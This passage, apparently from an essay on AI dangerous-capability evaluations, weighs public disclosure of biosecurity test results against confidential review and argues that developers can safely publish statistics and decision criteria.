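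The reanalysis didn't need full public access, because a few trusted researchers at SecureBio and RAND worked with the participants' records. That is a good reason to withhold transcripts from the public. But neither Marcus nor Ho and Berg were chosen as reviewers, and they needed only numbers and a clear description of the methods, which developers can usually publish safely.

Openness also makes it harder for companies to hide bad results. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before its withdrawal. Unlike drug trial data, though, hazardous biological details might help someone cause harm. Confidential review could address both concerns, as long as the company can't choose a friendly reviewer or suppress the conclusion.

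The strongest reason for secrecy is that researchers can't take back a published method once people have copied it, even though they can correct a mistaken conclusion. The risk also grows with the number of groups that know a dangerous finding. If ten groups know it and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. Evaluators should therefore consult others who hold similar material before releasing anything doubtful.

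Supporters of openness can argue that much of the information is already in scientific papers and that defenders need it too. This is persuasive for ordinary laboratory methods but less so for an evaluation transcript, in which a model and a specialist may together have found the relevant papers, rejected the bad advice and put the rest in order.

Neither argument for secrecy applies to most of what the 2025 reports left out. Confidence intervals, expert baselines and the number of test runs give an attacker nothing useful. None of the three reports met the criterion of stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. A developer can state this without revealing any test questions, and doing so would give critics a specific claim to test.
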